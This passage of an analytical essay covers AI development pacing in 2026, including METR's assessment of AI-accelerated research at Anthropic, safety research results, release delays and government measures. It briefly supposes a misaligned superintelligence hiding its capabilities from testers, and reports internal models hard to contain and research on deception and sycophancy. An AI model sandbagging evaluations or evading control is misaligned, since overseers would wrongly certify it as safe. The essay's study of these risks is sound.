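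At present, developers usually judge for themselves whether to stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a condition for stopping, but Anthropic itself decides whether it has been met.

Events in 2026 show the problem with this. In August, Anthropic acknowledged in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

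Both versions of the report could be true, but the public one would have left readers with a more reassuring impression. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a small and loosely worded survey of how people used its models.

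On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". So the framework led to a public admission before the company thought current models had reached the danger point. But by then outsiders had spent eleven weeks inside the company.

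Outside evaluators are the obvious alternative, and the first step in Amodei's plan is for every leading company to give them the same access as employees. He compares them to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because a government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator such as METR can publish its doubts, but it can't fine a company or halt a training run.

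METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep other developers from using it to speed up. The worry is legitimate, since rivals would want the details of how AI accelerates AI research. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR about the evidence and Anthropic about the need to hide it.

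A misaligned superintelligence might also realise that people were testing it and hide how capable it was. Even testers with full access to a company could then wrongly certify its AI. For this reason, Häggström criticises Amodei's claim that everyone would know if a country of geniuses in a data centre existed.

### Is safety research keeping up?

METR's November assessment is the best public evidence on how fast AI capabilities are advancing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

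The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. METR estimated that the index for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

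The estimate depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that reasonable alternatives give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that METR was measuring well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check. Progress on messier work may be slower. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

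Nobody has an equivalent index for safety, so there is no ratio to calculate. The available experiments give a mixed picture.

AI speeds up some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) set AI agents to work on ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is encouraging, but the experimenters had already identified the faults and knew how to measure them, and no such measure exists for an alignment problem that nobody has noticed.

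Deciding which research is worth doing seems to be harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. If the model judged each pair once, it got about 55 right, and guessing would do that well about 4 per cent of the time. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. With so few pairs, exact comparisons are unreliable, but there is no sign that this kind of judgement improved as the models became more capable.

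If experts agree with one another only about three-quarters of the time on which of two proposals is better, the broad scientific consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence demands may be a long way off.

Results on whether alignment training carries over to new situations are also mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Anthropic models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas that were very different from the training cases. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score but didn't help on separate audits. In December, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape a model's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

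These findings suggest that capability is growing faster than the knowledge needed to certify a superintelligence as safe. AI most accelerates work whose results can be clearly scored, which includes much of capability research but not the hardest parts of safety research. The findings don't show that alignment is impossible, and the experiment with ethical advice shows that some training generalises surprisingly well.

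### Has anyone slowed down?

Anthropic has slowed its frontier work a little. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to other areas, alignment in particular. Under differential development, this transfer may matter more than the delay, because it speeds up alignment research while slowing frontier research.

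Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will also slow development by waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Amodei wants a law that would require a much longer wait, which Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI*, puts at 60 to 90 days.

A rough calculation shows how much such waits could achieve. Suppose each generation of models takes six months, and that all progress stops during the wait. Starting from METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace:

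| Wait after each new model | Pace compared with no wait | Pace compared with the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.9 times |
| 14 days | 93% | 1.8 times |
| 60 days | 75% | 1.4 times |
| 90 days | 67% | 1.3 times |

The company would have to wait about 164 days to return to the old rate. The six-month figure is invented, and the table exaggerates the effect because engineers can keep working with older models during the wait. Anthropic's present rule therefore demonstrates a waiting period more than it slows development. It may still be useful, since a company that has practised a short wait can more easily lengthen it.

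Companies may also be slowing their *releases*. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

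Delaying a model's release protects customers and the public from misuse, but it protects much less against an intelligence explosion, which would begin inside a company. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

Governments have mostly asked for access and promises. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Commerce Department then used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June to 1 July. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare judges that this amounts to licensing in practice, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model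 Licensing System*. These cases show that the government can hold back a finished model within days. The Information reported that, as of early November, the government was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't check what standard it applies.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding.

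On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact is still a proposal for principles, which Burnham has indicated should come before a dedicated British law.

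None of these measures yet limits how fast a company may improve its models. The five principles Amodei wants in American law would set such limits. Besides risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, they include speed limits on AI that improves itself and rules on the overall pace of frontier AI development.

### Acceleration by another name?

Critics say that managed development, as companies practise it, amounts to acceleration. Anthropic says that AI is dangerous but builds it anyway, and in 2026 it improved its AI about twice as fast as before. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company calling for restraint is winning the race. He denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable and argues that regulation can change what companies find profitable. He doesn't think the industry can restrain itself, and observes that Amodei was not worried enough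 to delay Anthropic's public offering.

Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead gives a careful company more influence, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". His defence is what he calls a race to the top. When Anthropic adopts a safety practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it. He asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice.

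He had some success in September. Within a day or so of his essay, Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces the reply. This is evidence that rivals copy safety measures. But letting evaluators in barely reduces a company's lead, whereas a long delay could eliminate it, so a race to the top is most likely to spread the practices that hardly slow companies down.

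Some accelerationists support pacing because a disaster could set the industry back by years, so a careful pace might bring superintelligence sooner. Rao (2026) writes in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". An advocate of managed development could welcome the support, since a measure that prevents a disaster is worth having whatever its backers want. But the alliance would end as soon as safety required a delay that made superintelligence arrive later overall.

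Investors have not yet had to choose. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent on the day it announced the six-week delay. Investors may have thought caution would make the company more valuable, or that six weeks would make no difference.

The charge is too strong if it means that managed development can never slow anything. A law requiring 90-day waits would slow companies more than anything they have done voluntarily, and the plan in *AI 2040* would delay superintelligence by a decade. The charge is much closer to the truth about a company acting alone, because the company can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses. Anthropic's delay was not triggered by a failed condition. Rojas reports that Amodei presented it as a higher standard of safety, not as a response to any specific incident.

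Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research, and he wants democracies to stay ahead of China throughout. If the American lead is still about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, a six-week delay by every American company would use up almost a quarter of it, and a one-year delay would be twice as long as the lead itself. Tighter export controls might lengthen the lead, but Amodei complained in January that American policymakers had largely rejected the measures he wanted. Without a longer lead, the extra year requires an agreement with China, and he still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".
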